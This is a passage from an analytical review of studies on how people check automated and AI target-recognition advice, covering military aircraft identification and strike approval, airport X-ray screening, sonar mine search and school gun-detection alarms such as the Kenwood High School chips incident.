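The figures for algorithm aversion are much less reliable. Kahn and colleagues report that the public rejected correct advice in 45.1 percent of trials and cadets in 44.4 percent, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias. They describe these as trials in which the AI contradicted the participant. But each participant had five easier rounds, with an AI adviser in about four-ninths of them, which gives roughly 1,560 such trials for the public and 524 for cadets. The paper's totals are almost the same, though the AI should have contradicted the participant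 in only about half of those trials. The count therefore seems to include people who were already right, heard the AI agree, and kept their answer. If so, much of the reported aversion consists of these correct answers.

Participants always received advice before they could revise an answer, so the experiment also couldn't measure reliance in the narrow sense of trusting a machine when it gives no alarm. A cadet who resists a wrong label may still overlook a threat that the machine hasn't flagged.

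Training is only one possible reason the cadets were harder to mislead than the public. West Point teaches all cadets about AI and about making decisions with it, and they scored higher on every measure of AI background. They also tended to disagree that AI is more accurate than humans, whereas the public tended to agree. But West Point selects its cadets, and these averaged 77 percent in practice, against 52 percent for the public. They were also mostly men at one American academy, whereas the public sample was mostly women, came from nine countries and was surveyed three years earlier. In the adjusted analysis, AI background did not predict automation bias, and neither did practice scores or attitudes to AI, although 870 trials might be too few to reveal a modest effect. Randomly assigning some cadets to take the AI training before the test and others after it would be a much better test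 of whether training helps.

Defense One's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), goes beyond what the experiment showed. Horowitz was more careful, telling the outlet that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

### Approving a strike

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published online in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, examines decisions to authorise an attack rather than to identify an object. Its two experiments involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a detailed replica of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting. *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, a University of Haifa project page that appears to describe the same research, outlines a basic comparison in which participants would assess intelligence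 about a target, supplied by either AI or human analysts, in a simulated scenario.

According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the experiments found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike was likely to cause high collateral damage. Explaining the system's recommendations reduced the aversion. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes what is evidently the same study, which Shereshevsky conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve strikes when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI system, but more detailed information eliminated the gap. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias but stresses that this is one study with clear limitations. His account omits the size of the difference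 and its margin of error, so it's hard to say how much the source of the information would affect an actual decision.

A reader of the paper who commented on the Schneier on Security post says that the second experiment showed three items of source data with each strike scenario. The reader also says that men, political conservatives and people with more vengeful feelings towards the adversary approved more strikes. If that summary is right, approval depended partly on participants' feelings about the enemy, which have no bearing on whether the machine had identified the right target.

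The comparison with human officers also does not show how many wrong recommendations people accepted. For example, participants could have approved 95 percent of wrong recommendations from human officers and 85 percent of those from AI, trusting the AI less but still accepting most of its mistakes. A finding of "no automation bias" in this design can mean that people deferred too much to both, but no more to the machine than to the person.

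Describing the difference as algorithm aversion also assumes the AI was at least as reliable as the officers. A soldier who trusts an experienced intelligence officer more than a system of unknown accuracy may be making a sensible choice.

### Fewer approvals and better approvals

An approval rate combines the share of right recommendations that people approve with the share of wrong ones they approve, and the two matter separately. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 800 identify a real military target and 200 do not. The table compares three hypothetical reviewers.

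| | Right recommendations approved | Wrong recommendations approved | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient reviewer | 720 of 800 | 120 of 200 | 84% |
| Discerning reviewer | 720 of 800 | 20 of 200 | 74% |
| Cautious reviewer | 640 of 800 | 100 of 200 | 74% |

The discerning and cautious reviewers approve the same number of strikes. The discerning reviewer rejects 100 of the 120 wrong strikes that the lenient reviewer approves, without rejecting any more real targets. The cautious reviewer rejects only 20 of those wrong strikes and rejects 80 more real targets than the lenient reviewer does. A survey that recorded only approval rates would show no difference between the discerning and cautious reviewers.

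The cautious reviewer does less harm overall than the lenient one if a wrong strike is more than four times as harmful as a missed target, because she misses four more real targets for each wrong strike she prevents. She has moved her decision threshold but is no better at separating right recommendations from wrong ones. To determine whether a reviewer's threshold or her accuracy in separating them has changed, researchers need recommendations whose correctness they know.

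Approving a strike also involves more than identifying the target. An officer may accept that a building is a headquarters but refuse to attack it because too many civilians live next door, so her refusal doesn't measure her trust in the label. Caution about civilians alone can't explain the Israeli result, because participants approved more strikes when the same kind of recommendation came from a human. That caution may still have amplified the result, since people may want a more familiar source when a mistake would kill more people.

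The finding on explanations is ambiguous in the same way. The abstract of *Black Box Warfare* reports that explanations led to more thoughtful evaluation. Source data can help a reviewer spot a weak recommendation, but they can also make a wrong one look well founded. Explanations improved judgment if they led people to approve more right recommendations and no more wrong ones, but they only made people more lenient if approvals of both rose. Either effect could close the gap between AI and human sources.

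### Why the experiments disagree

Studies in which researchers knew the correct answers can be roughly compared by the share of otherwise correct answers that people got wrong because of wrong advice. The rates for the public and the cadets rest on the assumption that their accuracy in practice carried over to the timed rounds, which were easier.

| | What people could check | Accuracy of the advice | Right answers lost to wrong advice |
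|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues, students | Their memory of a picture | 50% | about 53% |
| Kahn and colleagues, public | An aircraft's visible features | 50% | about 35% |
| Face matching, 2024 | Two photos | 95% | about 30% |
| Kahn and colleagues, cadets | An aircraft's visible features | 50% | about 10% |

Wrong advice did the most harm when people had little to check it against. Comparing experiments is risky because they also differed in almost every other way, but results within individual experiments show the same pattern. Participants in the missile simulation reversed their decisions more often when they were unsure, and Horowitz and Kahn got participants to switch their answers more often by hiding a feature of the aircraft. Ambiguity is the best-supported explanation for why people accept a wrong identification. It can't fully explain why the public and the cadets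 responded differently, since both groups saw the same aircraft, but the cadets were much better at identifying them, so pictures that left others guessing were probably clear to many cadets.

Feedback may also have affected how readily people accepted the advice. In Wiczorek and Meyer's quality-inspection experiment, students who got feedback throughout made much better use of a good aid. In the aircraft task, people learned during practice whether they were right, so they had some idea of their own ability before they received any advice. Participants in the missile simulation got no feedback, and they underestimated themselves relative to a robot that was guessing. People in both experiments were never told afterwards whether the adviser had been right, which might have let them discover that it was useless. Such feedback is often missing in real targeting too, since officers may not learn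 for weeks, if ever, whom a strike killed.

Random advice makes experiments easy to interpret, because the ideal response is to ignore it, but armies would not buy a system that gave it. A participant who never read advice that was right half the time would show no automation bias in these tasks, but would lose the help of a good system by doing the same with it. When a system is right 95 percent of the time, following every label is a reasonable policy, and the few wrong labels become more dangerous. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Experiments with random advice could therefore understate how often people accept a good system's rare mistakes. The position of those mistakes in a series may also matter.

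The evidence on stakes is more consistent than it first appears. In the missile simulation, people were less willing to switch towards killing than away from it. In the Israeli experiments, they were most reluctant to follow AI when many civilians were at risk. Shereshevsky argues that legal scholars often assume officers will rubber-stamp AI recommendations, and overlook broader research showing that people avoid relying on machines when the risks are high. Both sets of results suggest that he is right to question the assumption. But despite their caution about killing, participants in the missile simulation who had first said "civilian" still gave way to the robot about half the time.

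Whether the adviser is a machine seems to matter less than the terms "automation bias" and "algorithm aversion" suggest. Cadets and young members of the public responded almost identically to AI and human advisers. In the full nine-country sample, the human was more persuasive when both advisers were described as well tested, but the AI was more persuasive when both were described as still in testing. Holbrook and colleagues did not include a human adviser for comparison, so their participants might have deferred just as often to a confident stranger. The Israeli study found a clearer preference for humans. Its participants were assessing intelligence about a proposed strike, and they may have had specific ideas about what an intelligence officer knows that a machine does not.

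### From surveys to operations

No real lives were at stake in these experiments. Holbrook and colleagues asked participants whether they had taken the task seriously and dropped online participants who said they hadn't. Interviews with the students afterwards also suggested that they had. But taking a simulation seriously is very different from being responsible for a death. The researchers point out that remembering symbols on pictures bears no resemblance to military identification, and they call for tests with soldiers and police. The cadets earned a small course bonus for completing the survey, whatever their answers.

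It is unclear whether study conditions make people more or less likely to accept a machine's advice. People with nothing at stake may accept it to save effort, but they may also keep their first answer because they don't care enough to reconsider. Military personnel who know that researchers are watching may check an AI recommendation more carefully than they would on a night shift. According to press reports, Israeli officers approved targets from the Lavender system in seconds, in a very different working environment from a survey that gives people time to think.

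Surveys leave out most of what happens over months of work. An officer who has seen a system succeed hundreds of times has a reason to trust it that a survey participant who sees 10 or 12 trials doesn't. She may also be tired, under pressure to produce targets, or following an order about when to accept the system's output. Kahn and colleagues note that if standard procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, errors will follow even if no operator is biased. An experiment on individual judgment can't detect that problem.

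Comparisons within an experiment are more likely to carry over to other settings than absolute rates are. It's reasonable to expect uncertain officers to accept wrong labels more often than confident ones, because the pattern appears in different tasks and has an obvious explanation. There is much less reason to expect an army's officers to reverse 58 percent of their decisions, or only 8 percent, because those figures depend on how hard the researchers made the pictures and how often they had the adviser give a wrong answer.

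The Israeli study has the most relevant participants and interface, but its central result concerns approval, so an army can't use it to estimate how many wrong targets its officers would let through. An army could measure this in an exercise, where the organisers know which vehicles are decoys and which buildings are empty. Officers could use their usual system for several weeks while the organisers count how many of its wrong recommendations the officers approve and how many of its right ones they refuse.

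## How do the order of images and the type of error affect the operator?

In many of the experiments on military identification, the advice was wrong half the time. At a checkpoint or in a search for naval mines, both threats and the software's misses are much rarer. How an operator treats an image can depend on the last few hundred images she has seen and the kinds of mistakes the software made in them.

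### Missing what rarely appears

People miss targets more often when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. When Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images that contained a target from 50 to 1 percent in 2005, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7 to 30 percent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Older research had found that people overlook rare signals, but those signals appeared only briefly. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that screeners and radiologists can look at an image for as long as they choose. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and American airport screeners are still prone to the effect.

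*Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* gives two possible reasons. People may demand stronger evidence before they say "threat", or they may stop searching too early.

A stricter threshold alone could account for Wolfe's figures. If people flagged 5 percent of the target-free images when half the images contained a target, their d′ was 3.1. If d′ then stayed the same, the threshold must have moved by almost one standard deviation to produce the rise in misses, and false alarms would have fallen to about 0.5 percent. According to the formula for the best threshold, someone who considers both errors equally harmful should move it even further, by about 1.5 standard deviations, and would miss nearly half of the rare targets. Becoming less ready to report a threat when threats are rare is therefore reasonable if both errors are equally harmful, but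 it is dangerous at a checkpoint, where a miss is by far the worse error.

Telling a screener to report weaker evidence won't help if she stops searching before her eyes reach the knife, because she has no evidence to compare with a threshold. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people at a prevalence of 10 or 50 percent and attributed most misses of rare targets to drifting attention. If they are right, shorter shifts might help more than stricter instructions.

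Threats are more common for a reviewer who sees only the software's alarms than for one who screens every item, and far rarer for one who checks the items the software has passed. The earlier calculation for the "either" rule assumed that a person checking passed items would still catch 90 percent of the threats among them. If she caught only 70 percent, she and the software would together miss an average of 1.5 of the 100 threats instead of 0.5.

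### Fictional threats in real bags

Many airports try to counter the effect with threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener responds as usual and learns whether she found the threat, which is feedback she almost never gets from real threats. Projection also makes threats less rare and measures her performance. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening if their hit rate on these images falls below a minimum.

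All of this depends on the images looking real, because screeners may otherwise learn to look for signs that a threat was inserted instead of for the threat itself. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners at a European airport rate 600 such images. The screeners judged that 24 percent contained a visible flaw, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and that 26 percent showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. Altogether, 34 percent had at least one of these problems.

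The problem was mostly with images of trays of loose items. Screeners found 65 percent of these unrealistic, compared with 8 percent of images in which the threat was inside a bag. The airport could project more threats into bags and fewer into trays, but if it stopped projecting them into trays altogether, screeners might pay less attention to trays.

Screeners at this airport found 88 percent of the projected threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues think such figures probably overestimate the hit rate for real threats, because unrealistic images should be easier to spot. They consider the scores more useful for comparing screeners, since those who do well on projected threats also tend to do well on a separate certification test.

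It is much less certain that projection helps screeners find real threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues argue that it still serves its purpose because two-thirds of the images looked realistic, but they did not test this. Threats also remain uncommon even with projection, so it may remove only part of the low-prevalence effect. Adding test items has some laboratory support. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports a benefit, after most earlier remedies had done little. An airport could test whether projection helps by varying how often it projects threats and comparing how many hidden weapons its screeners find in covert tests.

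### Why false alarms and misses should have different effects

Joachim Meyer, one of the two researchers who ran the quality-inspection experiment, distinguished compliance (acting on an alarm) from reliance (relaxing when there is no alarm) because an operator needs different information for each. Whether she should act on an alarm depends on how often alarms are real, so false alarms should reduce compliance. Misses should reduce reliance, because they make the absence of an alarm a weaker sign of safety.

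The two settings of the mine detector simulated by Knocton and colleagues illustrate this:

| | Marked images that contain a mine | Unmarked images that contain no mine |
|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | 87% | 80% |
| Lower threshold | 79% | 88% |

When the threshold drops, a well-informed operator should become a little more sceptical of the marks and a little less worried about unmarked images.

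Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) report in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* that, in earlier studies, misses and false alarms each reduced both compliance and reliance, and false alarms reduced compliance more. In one of those studies, by Dixon and colleagues, participants did a tracking task while an automated aid monitored a system. They watched the raw data themselves when the aid tended to miss problems. If it tended to raise false alarms instead, they had to check each alert, which slowed them down and led to more mistakes even when the alerts were right.

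One reason for the overlap is that operators notice false alarms more easily than misses. An operator may never learn of a threat the machine missed, but when she checks an alarm and finds nothing, she knows at once that the machine was wrong. She may then stop trusting it altogether, even when it raises no alarm. When threats are rare, the imbalance can be extreme, because nearly all of the machine's mistakes may be false alarms.

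People who have heard too many false alarms may begin to ignore real ones. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, and Knocton and colleagues note that its strength depends on the positive predictive value. An alarm that takes little effort to check may not have this effect, because the operator can look each time instead of deciding in advance whether to believe it.

### Catching the software's mistakes

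Matzen and colleagues, at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, ran five online experiments in which alarms were very easy to check. Each image contained ten letters on a cloudy background, and participants had to say whether one was a perfect T among shapes resembling an L. In the first experiment, 37 people working alone answered correctly 80 percent of the time and found 74 percent of the targets.

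In the second experiment, simulated software drew a box around the letter it took for a T. The 208 participants knew that it could be wrong but not how often, and they got no feedback. The software's mistakes were divided equally among false alarms, misses, and images in which the box surrounded the wrong letter while a real T appeared elsewhere. In this last case, a participant who simply trusted the box would answer "target present" and be right by accident. Copying the software would therefore score better than its official accuracy suggests:

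| Images the software marked correctly | Score from copying the software | Participants' average score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 87% |
| 70% | 80% | 91% |
| 90% | 93% | 96% |
| 95% | 97% | 97% |

People did better than the software except when it was right 95 percent of the time, whereas the face-matching participants did worse than the system they were checking. In this task, people almost never overruled a correct label, probably because a glance inside the box was enough to confirm it.

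Participants were much better at rejecting false alarms than at finding what the software had missed. With software that was 90 percent accurate, they rejected 89 percent of its false alarms but found only 52 percent of the Ts it had left unmarked. That is well below the 74 percent found without any software, even though the second experiment used workers with a better record. Participants apparently searched less thoroughly when no box appeared.

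Some people also rejected significantly fewer of the software's false alarms when it was right 95 percent of the time than when it was right half the time, possibly because a machine's rare mistakes are hard to notice for the same reason that rare weapons are. The later experiments did not consistently reproduce this finding.

The third experiment, with 587 participants, varied the share of the software's mistakes that were false alarms. When the software was 90 percent accurate, people rejected 89 percent of the false alarms if two-thirds of its mistakes were false alarms, but only 50 percent if one-third were. They also found more of the Ts that the software missed when false alarms were common (44 percent compared with 26 percent), but this difference was not statistically significant. Frequent false alarms seem to have encouraged people to check the boxes, whereas the cry-wolf effect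 would have led them to ignore true alarms as well. At 70 percent accuracy, however, a larger share of false alarms brought no such benefit.

Matzen and colleagues then tried to make people more watchful by changing the instructions. In the fourth experiment, they told some participants that images without a T were the most important to get right. These participants found 36 to 51 percent of the Ts that the software missed, depending on its accuracy, compared with 20 to 30 percent among those told that all images mattered equally. In the fifth, they warned some participants directly that the software might miss a T and asked them to watch for this. That group found only 30 to 32 percent, no better than people given a general warning about errors. The first instruction may have worked because it got people to search every unmarked image, while the warning made them aware of the problem without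 changing how they searched.

The choice of workers made a larger difference than most of the instructions. Participants in the second experiment, who held a qualification for consistently good work, rejected 89 percent of the false alarms. Those in the fourth experiment, who did not hold it, rejected 55 percent, although the software had the same accuracy and the same mix of mistakes. Individuals also differed more than the averages suggest. In the third experiment, most people who saw only false alarms rejected nearly all of them, while a minority accepted nearly all of them. A group with an average of 64 percent can therefore include many people who always check and some who hardly ever do.

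Searching for letters is much simpler than reading an X-ray image, where the operator often can't tell by looking inside the coloured frame whether the material is explosive. False alarms will probably be harder to reject at a checkpoint than they were in these experiments. The finding that misses are hard to catch is more likely to hold there, because the operator still has to search the whole image with no mark to guide her.

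### Telling people how often the machine is wrong

Knocton and colleagues tested whether operators use a detection aid better if they know its error rates. Their 70 participants, mostly students, looked for mines with and without the aid. All of them used it at both thresholds, but only half were told which threshold was in use and how often to expect false alarms.

When the detector was set to report mines more readily, the uninformed participants did too. Their threshold moved by 0.11 standard deviations, less than a quarter as far as the detector's. They followed the extra alarms instead of discounting them, which is the opposite of the cry-wolf effect. The informed participants kept about the same threshold at both settings, which made more sense because mines were equally common and harmful throughout.

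Neither the detector nor knowing its setting made people significantly better at telling mines from harmless objects. Participants were right 84 percent of the time in their second unaided session, compared with 81 and 82 percent with the detector, which was right 83 percent of the time alone. At the setting with more false alarms, their sensitivity was significantly lower than in the second unaided session. If their errors had been independent of the detector's, an ideal combination of the two could have reached about 92 percent. The participants were novices and were still learning during the first session, when they scored only 70 percent.

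The information was also confusing. The script said that the detector would raise a false alarm on 12 or 24 percent of "the trials", but those rates applied only to images without a mine. Across all images, the rates were 6 and 12 percent. Knocton and colleagues suggest that future studies tell operators the positive predictive value, which would avoid this problem and show how likely an alarm is to be correct. Operators would need a second figure for unmarked images to know how far to rely on the absence of an alarm.

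### Searching through the night

Trained operators did no better with automatic marks in a more realistic study. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) analysed results from 36 American military personnel who had trained to find threats on the seabed. They scrolled through sonar scans in four sessions over about 24 hours without sleep or caffeine. In three sessions, software circled possible targets, and they accepted or rejected each circle. The other session had no circles and took place on the first morning or evening, when they were still alert.

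While alert, participants found 79.4 percent of the targets with the circles and 78.7 percent without them. They did not make fewer false alarms with the circles either. Each scan contained only five main targets, so one target changed a person's hit rate by 20 percentage points, and the study could have missed a small benefit. The software's accuracy is secret, so it is impossible to say how much the operators could have gained from it.

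Lack of sleep did not reduce the hit rate, which stayed close to 80 percent, although participants finished faster. Experience with the task is a more likely explanation than the software. Nobody worked without the software at night for comparison, and an earlier study by the same group found that operators also kept up their performance without it.

Participants' average confidence in their false alarms rose from 2.11 at the start to 2.46 after the night, on a scale from 1 to 5, while their confidence in correct detections stayed about the same. They had therefore become worse at telling correct detections from false alarms. The evidence for the rise is moderate because the data were only about three times as likely if confidence had changed as if it had not. This matters because naval operators must report their confidence, and commanders use it to decide what to send to confirm or destroy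 a suspected mine.

Participants' trust in the software also fell, from 3.40 to 2.91 on a seven-point scale. Smith and colleagues attribute this mainly to fatigue, but the sleepless sessions always came last, so longer exposure to the software's mistakes may also have lowered trust.

### One false alarm at the end

If mistakes build up distrust, their timing may matter. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) asked 364 people online to imagine they were military operators looking for security risks or moderators protecting children on social media. Each saw 14 images with labels from a simulated AI. For most participants, the AI made one false alarm, either on the first image, on the last image or at a random point. Others saw no mistakes. A separate group had rated in advance how serious each possible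 false alarm would be. After the last image, participants rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 5.

Trust averaged 3.11 when the mistake came first and 3.01 when it came last, and was highest when there was no mistake. Trust averaged 3.03 in the groups assigned to serious mistakes and 3.27 in those assigned to minor ones. Order and severity together had the largest effect. A serious false alarm in the last image left trust at 2.72, compared with 3.35 for a minor one in the same position. One participant explained, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

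Some of the averages include people in the "serious" or "minor" mistake groups who saw no mistake. When Freel and colleagues excluded them, timing and severity each still had a significant effect, but their interaction no longer did (p = 0.08). The evidence that late, serious mistakes are especially damaging is therefore weaker than it appears from the averages.

The evidence for a difference between the two settings is weaker still. A serious mistake at the end reduced trust by 0.85 points in the military setting and 0.55 in the social-media setting, compared with no mistake. Only the military drop was statistically significant after a strict correction for the many comparisons, but that doesn't establish that the two drops differ. The published significance levels imply a standard error of roughly a quarter of a point, so the 0.3-point gap between the drops could easily be due to chance.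 The main analysis found no overall effect of setting.

Freel and colleagues suggest that people give more weight to what they have just seen. A mistake at the end also leaves the AI no chance to recover. Several participants in the social-media setting wrote that their opinion of the AI had improved after an early mistake because the remaining labels were right. Earlier robot studies had conflicting results on timing. One found that failures at the end damaged trust most, while another found that serious early mistakes did.

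### Stated trust and actual behaviour

Freel and colleagues measured what people said about the AI, but in the sonar studies such ratings did not match what people did. The sleepless operators reported less trust in the software by morning but still accepted about four-fifths of its correct marks and between a fifth and a quarter of its false ones. Knocton's participants trusted the detector about equally at both settings, but those who didn't know which setting was in use reported mines more readily at one than at the other. Those who knew the setting trusted the detector more but were not significantly more accurate.

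The low-prevalence effect has the best behavioural support, since it appears in many kinds of search and among professionals. The Sandia experiments also give consistent behavioural evidence that people find it harder to catch a machine's misses than its false alarms, but only on one simple task. The evidence that a high false alarm rate shifts the operator's own threshold is weaker, because the shift was small and was found in only one group of novices. Confidence in false alarms is only a rating, but operators give it as part of their job and others act on it, so a change in confidence can have consequences even if detection stays the same.

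So far, the effects of a late or serious false alarm have appeared only in the trust people report. Freel's design could not show whether behaviour changes too, because when the mistake came in the last image, participants had no further labels to accept or reject. Researchers could continue the series after the mistake and count how many true and false alarms people accept in the next hundred images.

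## How does human review work at checkpoints and in schools?

An airport screener who accepts a false alarm causes a bag search that takes a few minutes, but the same mistake at a school with gun-detection cameras can bring armed police to a teenager. Airports also train and test their reviewers much more thoroughly than schools seem to.

### Clearing an alarm at the checkpoint

When the explosives detector frames part of an X-ray image, the screener judges whether the material inside the frame could be explosive. She also searches the rest of the image for guns, knives and any bomb the detector missed. Many airports give her 15 seconds for both tasks, according to Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*.

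In on-screen alarm resolution, an officer decides from the image whether a flagged bag needs a search. Some countries still allow this because automated decision, which sends every bag with an alarm to a second officer, could slow the line.

European rules require screeners to complete at least six hours of image training and testing every six months and to take a break of at least ten minutes after about 20 minutes at the screen, according to Chavaillaz and colleagues. They also cite a four-year study of 5,717 screeners, whose detection improved quickly over roughly the first 50 hours of computer-based training and slowly after that.

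Airports were testing software that recognises guns and knives in 2019, and Huegli and colleagues still discussed it in 2025 as an addition that would improve results. At checkpoints without this software, a frame around a harmless item can distract the screener from a knife elsewhere in the bag.

### A frame in the wrong place

Huegli and colleagues measured this distraction in professional screeners at an international airport. The paper's abstract and method section list 112 screeners, but its highlights list 115. The researchers analyzed data from 99, after excluding 13 who had left trials incomplete or found unusually few threats.

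Each screener judged 534 colour X-ray images, of which 64 contained a bomb, 32 a gun and 32 a knife. A simulated explosives detector correctly framed 48 of the bombs. It also drew 32 wrong frames, and the three groups of screeners differed only in where these appeared:

| Group | On harmless bags | On bags with a gun | On bags with a knife |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms only | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Misplaced frames only | 0 | 16 | 16 |
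| Both | 16 | 8 | 8 |

The screeners knew the detector's hit and false alarm rates. They also knew that a frame might be wrong while a gun or knife lay elsewhere in the bag. They had practised on 66 images with feedback.

Even so, the knife detection rate was about eight percentage points lower for screeners who got misplaced frames than for those who got only ordinary false alarms. Screeners who got both kinds of error did about as badly on knives as those who got only misplaced frames. The group with both kinds of error also found significantly fewer guns than the false-alarm group, although Huegli and colleagues describe the effect as limited to items that are harder to identify.

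The average loss may understate the harm from each misplaced frame, because only half of the knife images in the group with only misplaced frames had one. If the whole loss came from those images, a misplaced frame cut the chance of finding the knife by about 16 percentage points. At a real checkpoint, though, few knives would be in bags that set off a false explosives alarm. If the detector frames 6 to 20 percent of bags without explosives, at the same rate whether or not they contain a knife, a 16-point loss on those bags would mean one to three more missed knives in every 100.

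Each misplaced frame could do more harm at an airport than it did in the experiment. For the group that saw only misplaced frames, a frame around something harmless always meant that there was a gun or knife elsewhere in the image, and screeners could learn this during practice. At an airport, almost every wrong frame is on a harmless bag, so a screener who has dismissed one has little reason to expect a threat elsewhere in the bag. Threats were also much more common in the experiment, at 24 percent of images, and Huegli and colleagues expect misplaced frames to distract screeners more when threats are rare.

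However, some of the misses might not have mattered at an airport. Screeners had to click on the threat before rejecting a bag, and only a click on the right object counted as a hit. A screener who rejected a bag because of a misplaced frame was therefore counted as missing the knife, but at an airport the bag would still have gone to a second officer. That officer might find the knife by opening the bag, though probably not by only swabbing it for explosives.

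Huegli and colleagues suggest that the frames made screeners stop searching too early. Response times didn't differ between the groups, so if screeners did search less of the bag, they must have spent longer on the framed area.

The wrong frames had no significant effect on bomb detection. Screeners found 90 to 93 percent of the bombs, compared with 75 percent for the detector alone. Even if they accepted every correct frame, they must have found at least 60 percent of the bombs the detector missed.

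Huegli and colleagues recommend sending every bag with an explosives alarm to secondary search while the screener keeps looking for weapons and for bombs the detector missed. The screener could then add to the detector's alarms but not cancel them. They argue that newer detectors based on computed tomography, with false alarm rates of 5 percent or less, would make this possible without extra staff. The experiment didn't test this arrangement, which would catch a knife in a flagged bag only if officers opened the bag or the screener still spotted the knife.

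### Students and professional screeners

Even a well-placed frame around a suspect object may help a professional less than a beginner. Chavaillaz and colleagues asked 30 certified screeners and 31 students to look for guns and knives in grey X-ray images, half of which contained one. Half of each group had an aid, which they could set to give no help, a warning about the whole bag, or a frame around the suspect object. The aid always raised an alarm when there was a threat, but it sometimes framed the wrong object or flagged a harmless bag. It was right 75 percent of the time.

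| | d′ | Threats flagged | Harmless bags flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners alone | 2.29 | 76% | 6% |
| Screeners with aid | 2.33 | 84% | 9% |
| Students alone | 1.15 | 48% | 11% |
| Students with aid | 1.49 | 67% | 15% |

The percentages are approximate, because they follow from the published averages for d′ and the decision threshold.

The aid improved the students' sensitivity but hardly changed the screeners'. The difference between the two gains narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), so on this measure the study is only modest evidence that beginners benefit more. The rate at which people marked the right object is stronger evidence. With the aid, it rose from 42 to 57 percent for students and from 74 to 78 percent for screeners. Even with the aid, students did much worse than screeners without it.

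The aid left the screeners' d′ unchanged but made them readier to reject a bag, so they found more threats and raised more false alarms. (The paper's discussion describes the opposite shift, which contradicts its own averages.) More rejections may be useful where a miss is far worse than a search, but an airport might get the same result by instructing screeners to reject bags more readily.

Screeners also followed the aid more than students did. They rejected 76 percent of the images with an alarm and cleared 96 percent of those without one, while students rejected 58 percent and cleared 88 percent. Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that experience helped the screeners judge how reliable the aid was.

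But skill alone could produce most of this gap. The aid's error rates imply that about 80 percent of the images with an alarm contained a threat and that all the images without an alarm were harmless. If both groups had ignored the aid and performed as well as their unaided colleagues, the screeners would have rejected about 62 percent of the images with an alarm and the students about 41 percent. The screeners would have cleared 94 percent of the images without an alarm and the students 89 percent. A screener who often agrees with the aid may therefore just be good at reading the images.

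The participants' own ratings are also little evidence that the screeners trusted the aid more. The two groups' average ratings did not differ significantly, and three of the 15 screeners who had the aid kept it off throughout. The task included no explosives, so it may have been too easy for the professionals to need help.

### From a school camera to the police

When software flags a possible gun in a school's security video, the reviewer sees a picture or a short clip. Unlike airport staff, the reviewer can't open a bag to check. The next person to examine the object may be a police officer.

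ZeroEyes told Undark that the analysts who review its alarms see no live video and that their screens stay blank until the software finds a possible gun. According to Undark, the process, from capturing the image to sending officers, is said to take less than five seconds. That would leave the analyst only a few seconds to decide.

Omnilert's software runs in more than 600 schools. In Baltimore County, Maryland, two groups review its alarms. The company's monitoring team looks first and forwards anything it takes for a gun, according to a spokesperson in The Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*. The district's safety staff then validate or cancel the alert, and notify the police only if they validate it. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) says other administrators also receive the alerts and cancellations,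 but only "for awareness purposes".

The district's reviewers handle relatively few alarms. A lawyer suing the district claims in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips* that the software raises 12 false alarms a day. Maryland's Inspector General for Education counted 9,500 cameras, so this rate would average about one false alarm per camera every two years. The guards at Baltimore city's walk-through scanners, by contrast, handle thousands of alerts each morning.

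Staff have received thousands of alerts since the district bought the software in 2023, and fewer than 1 percent required them to contact the police, according to The Banner's account of the inspector general's report. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* reports that the lawsuit presents the same finding as more than 99 percent false alarms. The two statements aren't equivalent, because an alert can be correct without requiring a call to the police, as it would be if the software flagged an officer's holstered pistol.

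Better figures may not come soon. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *MCSS Interim Report 2025* (2025) describes a two-year state study of weapon detection in middle and high schools, but the study's published reports will leave out information about individual schools and districts.

### Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County with friends after football practice. He had been eating a bag of Doritos. Omnilert's software flagged something in his hand as a possible gun.

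The company's monitoring team also took the object for a gun and forwarded the image to the district within seconds. A spokesperson later blamed the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way Allen was holding it, and said the image still looked like a gun to most people. Police showed Allen the image, which he said looked like a bag of chips.

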